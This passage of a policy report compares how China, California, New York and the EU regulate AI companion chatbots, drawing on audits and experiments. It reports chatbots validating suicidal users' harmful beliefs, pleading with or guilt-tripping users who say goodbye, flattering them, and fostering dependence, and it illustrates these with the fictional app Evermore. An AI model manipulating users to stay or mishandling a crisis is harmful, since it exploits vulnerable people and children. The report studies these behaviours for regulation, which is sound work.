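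The most comparable large test of a time limit is China's 2019 rule for video games, which restricted minors to 90 minutes of online play on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues analyzed more than 7 billion hours of play from Chinese accounts and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell, as they reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. Their data didn't identify which accounts belonged to minors, so play by adults could have hidden a drop among children. The data also covered only one segment of the industry, and the study didn't evaluate the much stricter limits of 2021. The findings give reason to doubt that a national time limit works automatically, but they are weak evidence about what a locked one-hour limit on a single app would do.

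There is even less reason to assume that the reminders that California's SB 243 and China's Measures require shorten use, because users can dismiss them.

### How chatbots answer suicidal users

Audits have found that products differ widely in how they respond to users in crisis. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six people in crisis, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. Most of the team works for IMDA, a Singaporean government agency. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The simulated user had suicidal thoughts in all of them and also had a suicide plan in half.

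A second language model then counted harmful behaviors in the replies, such as validating harmful beliefs or drawing the user away from other people. Six expert reviewers had assessed the definitions of these behaviors. The table shows how often a conversation contained at least five instances.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
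| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

When simulated users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. New York and California already required a referral in that situation. The result doesn't prove a violation, because the simulated users were Singaporean and the team didn't test compliance with any law. But a company whose app behaved this way in California would have trouble defending its protocol.

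Grok recognized the crisis in 85% of conversations but still frequently gave harmful replies. When users had a plan, Replika's average rose from 6 harmful behaviors per conversation to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. A rule that requires only a hotline number would not prevent most of these replies, so California's additional duty to prevent harmful content addresses the more serious failure. Grok's results are also a reason for the rules to cover general-purpose chatbots.

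The scoring model, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as GPT-5.5 and may have scored it too favorably. It may also have responded more strongly to conversations in which the user spoke openly of a plan. These biases could affect the exact figures but probably don't explain a gap as large as the one between Replika and Claude.

Chatbots have more trouble with indirect language. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten bots with simulated teenagers. All of them responded to explicit mentions of suicide, but three missed the meaning of a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity." Her message illustrates why some states want more than a keyword filter. The two companion bots endorsed 58% of the teenagers' highly problematic proposals, compared with 25% for the eight therapy bots, though two products are too few to judge an industry.

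### What happens when the user declines help

A referral helps only if the person follows it up. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line information while searching online about suicide went on to call. It also notes that programs that promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes but, on average, not their behavior.

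In September 2026, researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general-purpose chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply.

The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support.

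Repeating a referral to outside help is only one part of a good response. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. The models asked what was keeping the user from seeking outside help in just 2% of the replies that urged it, although such barriers are central to suicide prevention training for laypeople.

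All 17 chatbots would probably satisfy a law that requires only an initial referral, but several might fail Oregon's requirement of a further intervention. However, the researchers tested the models directly, without the instructions and filters that consumer apps may add. They also don't specify how persistent a chatbot should be, because nobody has tested which kind of follow-up leads people to get help.

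Chatbots' replies may also change over longer relationships. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyzed about 47,000 turns of real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions and more often set boundaries or referred them elsewhere, a change that an audit of single conversations would miss.

*When Compliance Is Not Safety* criticizes current rules for not requiring evidence that crisis functions work reliably, including after major updates. Nepal and colleagues found a decline in newer versions, which supports that criticism. California's annual count of referrals won't provide the missing evidence, because it doesn't record what the chatbot did next or whether anyone called.

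### Age assurance

Most of the strictest rules depend on identifying minors, but researchers have published little on how well companion apps do so. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* found age verification procedures on five of the 15 companion platforms and four of the ten general assistants it examined. These figures don't measure how often the checks failed.

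In 2024 the US standards institute NIST reported that the best programs it tested for estimating age from faces were off by about three years on average on visa photos. An error of that size could make a 16-year-old appear to be 19. An operator can require an estimated age well above 18 to catch more children, but it will then have to ask more young adults for another proof of age.

Children can often evade age checks without having to fool a camera. Known workarounds for Replika's age gate and China's registration checks show that evasion is possible, but not how common it is. Error counts reported under Colorado's draft rules could be the first useful figures, but they would leave out children whom operators never identify as children.

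### Pleas to stay

The strongest evidence for restricting manipulative design concerns how apps respond when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having a language model chat briefly with each and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, gave no manipulative replies, which suggests that a companion app can work without them.

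The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 US adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. The table shows what they did afterward, on average.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| The character grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
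| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Because participants were randomly assigned to replies, the experiment shows that a neutral farewell lets people leave sooner. This is rare direct evidence that a design rule could change what users do. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages people sent after manipulative replies. In a sample of participants who kept writing after such a reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

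The extra time was short, though, and participants had only just started using the companion. The experiment didn't measure whether months of such replies cause dependence. In three sets of real chats, users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, so a rule on farewells would apply to a minority of them. The share exceeded half in the longest conversations, so the rule would still reach many of the most engaged users.

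The most effective reply used the phrase "before you go" to appeal to curiosity. Washington's rule on exits for minors targets appeals to guilt or distress instead, so it might not cover this reply unless a court treats the phrase as discouraging a break. China's ban on obstructing an exit by continuing the conversation fits it better. In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, needy or coercive replies did the most to make people want to quit the app. Companies therefore have their own reasons to remove those replies, but less reason to give up appeals to curiosity.

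Companion apps also use their menus and notifications to retain users. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, published in May 2026, Rauh and colleagues tested Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use and a paid subscription on each app, and two annotators independently reviewed the recordings of the later stages. The team found 276 dark patterns. Linky and Paradot rewarded users with in-app currency for turning on notifications. Linky then sent dozens of notifications a day, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

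When the researcher announced plans to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the characters expressed sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" The team sent only one such message per app, as a new user in November 2025, and didn't measure how the designs affect people. But the study shows that a regulator could learn a lot from a test account. A test account could also reveal pop-ups like the one from Character.AI recorded in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which warned people deleting their accounts, "You'll lose everything." Companies write these pop-ups themselves and can remove them in minutes.

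### Simulated relationships, memory and wellbeing

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues also tested the behavior that California's SB 1119 and New York's Article 48 restrict for minors. The researchers altered a language model to vary how relationship-seeking its behavior was, from cold and formal to simulating emotions and claiming lived experiences. They randomly assigned this setting, the conversation topic and access to earlier chats.

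Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones increased sadness at parting by 6 points out of 100 and interest in future AI companionship by almost 6 points. They improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month, and they had no lasting benefit for emotional or social health. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more developed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. They treat this pattern as an early sign of dependence, not a diagnosis.

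These results support limits on simulated relationships, but a rule that removed only the most extravagant declarations of love could leave users with a more appealing companion. Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions because the most intense ones put people off. Participants found the colder versions just as helpful and came to like them more over time. However, 15.8% of participants felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others.

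The case for switching off memory is weaker. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this had little effect on how much they liked it or on their wellbeing. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. The trial covered adults who had short conversations for a month, and the effect could be larger for a teenager who confides in a companion for a year. The trial also didn't test a separate concern of California's legislators, that memory could weaken a chatbot's safety measures.

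In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), 82% of companion users described only positive effects of the relationship, and some said it had helped them through serious mental health problems. The sample may leave out people who quit after a bad experience. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research as evidence that companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. In one of their studies, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

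That doesn't necessarily conflict with the lack of benefit in the longer trial by Kirk and colleagues, which studied a representative sample of adults over four weeks. The average for that group could hide a benefit for the loneliest people, as well as harm to others. A limit on warmth or time could protect one user from dependence and take away another's main source of comfort. Researchers could learn which users the restrictions help and which they harm by randomly assigning lonely adults to the restricted or the full version of the same companion. Some operators will soon have both versions, because New York's law lets them offer the full version only to users whose age they have checked.

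## The regimes compared, one design behavior at a time

The experimental case for restriction is strongest for companion AI that pleads with users to stay, but among the main regimes only China's clearly forbids this with adult users. The table shows how five sets of rules treat this and other design behaviors.

"Limited" means an operator can keep the behavior under certain conditions, or must take reasonable measures against it. "Unverified users" are minors and any adults who haven't passed an age check. Claiming to be human and claiming to have feelings have separate rows, as do romance and sex, because several laws treat them differently.

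| Design behavior | China | SB 243 | SB 1119 | New York Article 48 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human | Only disclosed, everyone | Only disclosed, known minors and adults likely to be misled | Limited, minors | Banned, unverified users | Only disclosed, everyone |
| Claiming feelings | Untouched | Untouched | Limited, minors | Banned, unverified users | Untouched |
| Claiming a relationship | Banned for minors if intimate | Untouched | Limited, minors | Banned, unverified users | Untouched |
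| Flattery | Limited, everyone | Untouched | Limited, minors | Banned, unverified users | Untouched |
| Remembering | Untouched | Untouched | Limited, minors | Limited, unverified users | Limited by data protection law, everyone |
| Unprompted contact | Untouched | Untouched | Limited, minors | Limited, unverified users | Untouched |
| Resisting the user's exit | Banned, everyone | Untouched | Limited, minors | Banned if emotional, unverified users | Limited if tied to a purchase, everyone |
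| Unlimited session length | Reminders for everyone, an extra notice for users showing dependence, optional limits for minors | Reminders, known minors | Limited, minors | Untouched | Untouched |
| Romantic role-play | Banned, minors | Untouched | Limited, minors | Banned, unverified users | Untouched |
| Sexual role-play | Banned, everyone | Limited, known minors | Limited, minors | Banned, unverified users | Largely untouched |
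| Response to a crisis | Calming replies for users in distress; intervention and a call to a contact if life is at risk | Referral required, everyone | Referral required, minors, plus a parent alert or hotline connection if danger is imminent | Promoting suicide banned, unverified users | Untouched |

Article 48 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of SB 1119 on July 1, 2027. The other three columns show rules already in force, although SB 243's duties toward known minors appear to end on January 1, 2027. New York's Article 47 separately requires an AI notice and a crisis referral for users of every age.

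General bans can also apply to behaviors marked "untouched." China prohibits operators from using any of these behaviors to manipulate users into harmful decisions or to make them dependent. In the EU, Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulation that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

### Which users the rules protect

Suppose an AI companion tells its user every night that she is the most interesting person it has ever met. In China, a regulator could act regardless of her age, but would probably have to show that the flattery made her dependent and damaged her relationships. In California, the operator would have to take measures against such flattery only if she was a child and the praise was out of proportion. New York's ban would apply unless an age check had shown that she was an adult. EU law would probably not restrict the flattery.

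Most US states offer adults little protection beyond notices and crisis referrals, but California and New York now restrict more companion AI behaviors for minors than China does.

Assemblymember Bores called New York's Article 48 "the strongest law in the country" for protecting children from predatory algorithms, LaCasse reports. It is the strictest on what a chatbot may say, but it doesn't stop teenagers from talking to one all night or require independent auditors to test chatbots. California's law restricts individual replies less but addresses both prolonged use and independent audits.

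Only the EU's data protection law limits a companion's memory of adult users, and no regime in the table specifically restricts unprompted messages to them. Legislators have apparently left both features alone because many adults want them, not because a rule would be hard to enforce.

Age is also an imperfect guide to who needs protection. Dong and Wang contrast China's categories of minors, adults and older people with the EU's AI Act, which also recognizes disability and a person's social or economic situation. They also cite Vietnam's AI law, which forbids using AI to exploit the weaknesses of groups that include children, disabled people and people without legal capacity. A 30-year-old with an intellectual disability could therefore benefit from a specific ban in Berlin, while the companion laws that apply in Los Angeles and New York treat this person like any other adult.

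### One app in four cities

Evermore is a fictional app with a single character, Daniel, who tells every user that he loves them. Daniel remembers what they confide, sends a message at ten each night ("I can't sleep, are you there?") and answers a goodbye with "Please stay, I hate being alone." The app's store page identifies Daniel as an AI, but the chat doesn't, and the app never asks users their age. The example is set in December 2026, and two of the users are a 34-year-old woman and a 15-year-old girl.

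In Shanghai, all of China's requirements already apply, assuming Evermore has a Chinese operating company. Evermore must collect each user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact, tell both users that Daniel is an AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. It must also remove the plea for both users, because a service has to stop promptly when a user asks to leave.

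The woman can keep the romance, the memory and the nightly message. If she starts answering it at ten and talking until four every night, the operator may have to treat this as a sign of dependence and show her a pop-up. Daniel probably can't engage in explicit role-play with her, because the ban on pornographic content, in City-Yuwa's translation, has no exception for adults.

The girl cannot use Daniel at all, even if her parents approve. She is old enough to use a nonromantic character without their consent, and Evermore would normally have to offer that character in minor mode.

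In Los Angeles, Evermore can leave the woman's Daniel as it is. SB 243 requires a crisis protocol and a warning that companions may not suit some minors. Evermore can argue that it doesn't have to tell her Daniel is an AI, since its store page already discloses this.

From January 1, 2027, the operator must determine each user's age or choose to protect every user as a child. A romance app can hardly choose the second option, because the text on GovBuddy would then extend nearly all of the children's protections to every user, including the measures against simulated romance. If the operator learns that someone is an adult, it may relax only the default settings, such as those for memory and time.

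If Evermore knows that the girl is a minor, it must now tell her that Daniel is an AI, remind her every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexual images and direct sexual encouragement. Daniel can still say that it loves her. From July 1, 2027, the operator must take reasonable measures against the romance, Daniel's claims to have feelings, and the plea. By default, memory and notifications will be off, and she will be limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Evermore can avoid these changes by excluding children, which is the obvious choice for an app with one romantic character.

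**New York City.** Article 47 already entitles both users to an AI notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, because Daniel has all three features in the law's definition. From January 1, 2027, Evermore can't offer either of them the current Daniel without an age check. Once the woman passes the check, she can have all of Daniel's current behaviors back, including the plea.

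The girl can have only a version of Daniel that claims no feelings or bond and doesn't bring up what she confided yesterday. The nightly message could continue if it announced, say, a new chapter of a story. The protection also depends on where she is, because under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), conduct falls wholly outside the state when the user is physically elsewhere. If she spent a weekend in New Jersey, which has no companion law, Article 48 wouldn't stop Evermore from giving her the original Daniel.

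**Berlin.** Since August 2, 2026, Evermore has had to give both users a clear AI notice by the first interaction, and the European Commission would probably expect reminders too. If either user asks whether Daniel is real, the app must say it is an AI. Since December 2, any selfies Daniel sends have also needed machine-readable marks. With the woman, Evermore can keep the romance, the memory, the nightly message and the plea, as long as it follows data protection law and doesn't use the plea to stop her from canceling a subscription.

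A regulator could argue that the app exploits the girl's age, but would still have to show that it caused or was likely to cause significant harm. Evermore's use of her data may be a more immediate problem. Germany has kept the GDPR's default age of 16 for children to consent to online data processing themselves, so Evermore needs a parent's authorization if it relies on consent. German youth protection law may also restrict sexual content. But neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifically prohibits Daniel from telling a 15-year-old that it loves her.

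The differences matter most in an emergency. Suppose the woman writes that she wants to die. In Shanghai, the operator has to intervene and promptly notify her emergency contact. In Los Angeles and New York, it has to refer her to a crisis service, and she decides whether to call. In Berlin, the AI Act doesn't specifically require the operator to do either.

### A general-purpose assistant with memory

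Evermore is easy to classify as a companion, but an assistant sold for office work and homework is harder to classify. A woman uses one for spreadsheets. Its saved notes mention that she is getting divorced, and one morning it asks how she slept.

The EU's disclosure duty applies to this assistant because it interacts with people, whatever they discuss. Article 48 covers the assistant because it gives ongoing, adaptive responses, and it does not qualify for the exemption for efficiency tools because it can talk about other subjects. Its memory and its question about her sleep do not affect either result.

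California's two laws share a definition that depends on what the system can do. The assistant probably meets it, since it can sustain a relationship across interactions. The exemption in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) covers bots used "only" for purposes such as productivity, but the assistant also discusses a divorce. If the developer removed the assistant's memory, the company could argue that the assistant no longer sustains a relationship and so falls outside both laws.

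In China, whether the Measures apply depends on the interaction the service provides. Comforting her about the divorce every night probably counts as continuous emotional interaction, while answering one question about sleep probably does not. An operator may have to look closely at how people use its assistant to find out. ByteDance and Alibaba reduced this uncertainty by removing custom characters from their assistants, a step that Quartz (2026) attributed to the new rules.

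Dong and Wang would replace the current wording with a list of covered products, including AI pets, virtual idols, nonmedical emotional support and simulated relatives, teachers or colleagues. The list would probably exclude the office assistant, because building a relationship is not its main function. That would simplify compliance for its developer, but the exit rule and the other protections would no longer cover the woman if she came to rely on it.

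A broad definition does little harm when the duty is light, as in the EU, where adding the required notice to an office assistant takes almost no work. New York combines a broad definition with twelve bans, so the same assistant needs a restricted version for anyone who hasn't passed an age check as an adult. China and California fall between these two, with narrower definitions than New York's and more demanding duties than the EU's.

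### What a violation could cost

The largest possible penalties differ by a factor of thousands. The table assumes that a startup earns $20 million a year worldwide, has 5,000 users under 18 in each place, and breaks one rule once with each of those users. The US amounts are theoretical, since courts would probably impose far less.

| Rules | How the penalty works | Maximum in this example |
|---|---|---|
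| China | Up to RMB 200,000 if the violation endangers life and causes harm | About $30,000 |
| SB 243 | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater | $5 million if every user proves an injury, or more if actual damages are higher |
| SB 1119 | $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation | $75 million, plus any damages |
| New York Article 48 | $25,000 per violation | $125 million if each case counts separately, plus damages and profits |
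| EU disclosure duty | 3% of turnover for a small company | $600,000 |
| EU ban on manipulation | 7% of turnover for a small company | $1.4 million |

EU fines rise with a company's turnover, so a company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined $1.5 billion for hiding that its chatbot is an AI. In China, the maximum fine for the same company would be about $30,000, using Latham & Watkins' dollar figure.

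There seems to be no public estimate of what compliance would cost a typical operator. A California Legislature fiscal analysis of an earlier version of SB 1119 found no objective estimate of how many operators the state has, but cited a figure of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide.

The Chinese fine is still weak compared with a rough estimate of staffing costs. The Measures don't require staff around the clock, but an operator might want them to handle emergencies and call users' contacts. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays. If each cost RMB 100,000 a year, the company would spend RMB 500,000 a year, two and a half times the maximum fine.

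The startup earns about $55,000 a day, so a suspension that stopped all its revenue for one day would cost it more than the largest fine. The threat of suspension may therefore deter companies that depend on app stores and regulators' goodwill, even though the fines are low. But the low fines would do little to deter a small developer that can close one app and open another.

Under New York's law, operators can't use their terms of service to make users waive liability, and courts can hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. A court could also order the company to shut down the chatbot, according to the Associated Press.

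The US penalties give a small company a strong reason to exclude minors. If the 5,000 young users each paid $10 a month, they would bring in $600,000 a year. The startup would have to use that money to fund a separate children's version, parental controls and repeated testing, while still risking penalties many times larger. The developer of a general-purpose assistant has more to lose by excluding teenagers, since they may continue to use it as adults, so it is more likely to build the restricted version.

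The EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the ban on manipulation, but a regulator has to prove so much first that the ban is a weaker deterrent than it seems.

### Duties that conflict

Evermore can't use one sign-up form everywhere. In Shanghai it must collect the user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. In New York it must generally delete the information from an age check immediately afterward. In Berlin it may collect only the data it needs, and it would have trouble justifying a compulsory emergency contact because no EU rule requires one. The contact also may not have agreed to share their phone number with a romance app.

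Regional versions solve this problem, but Evermore has to know where each user is to give her the right one. New York's rule depends on physical location, so a billing address isn't enough for someone who travels. The operator can estimate the location from the user's internet connection, which is less precise than satellite positioning but also less intrusive.

California's rules on evidence can prevent a child from having her account deleted. After an operator alerts a parent to an imminent danger, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, and it can't delete the child's account while it keeps them. A 15-year-old who recovers and wants to erase the whole episode would have to wait until she is at least 18. China's Measures, by contrast, give users the option to delete their chat histories. The California records could be important if the family sues, but if the law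 were changed to allow it, the operator could protect them just as well by closing the account to further use and storing a sealed copy.

Time limits can also interrupt help. SB 1119's default limits a child to one hour per session, with no express exception for a crisis. If the child mentions suicide after 59 minutes, the operator should end the ordinary chat but leave the hotline connection on the screen. That would satisfy both rules, because the limit applies to time with the chatbot, not to a call with a counselor.

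China's exit rule is harder to apply when a user writes "goodbye forever" and closes the window. Article 19 requires the service to stop, while Article 13 requires the operator to intervene if the user's life is clearly at risk. The operator can comply with both by ending the conversation and notifying the user's emergency contact. It shouldn't have the companion beg the user to stay, even though a plea might look like concern in this case.

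New York's memory rule lacks California's exception for a child's safety. A company that sells the same children's version in both states must either keep its chatbot from using warning signs from earlier conversations or risk violating New York's law.

The hardest conflict concerns vulnerable adults. An operator can't give extra protection to someone with a serious mental illness unless it learns about the illness. Dong and Wang propose that operators assess users' mental state and repeat the assessment when a user's behavior changes. They would forbid operators to use the results for commercial profiling or pricing, and would let users contest a rating and have a person review it.

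Those safeguards address misuse of the data but not its collection. A user who came to a companion because she didn't want anyone to know about her illness would have to reveal it or accept a score based on her behavior. A rule that gives every user the same protection, such as a ban on companions pleading with users to stay, avoids this problem because the operator doesn't need to know who is vulnerable.
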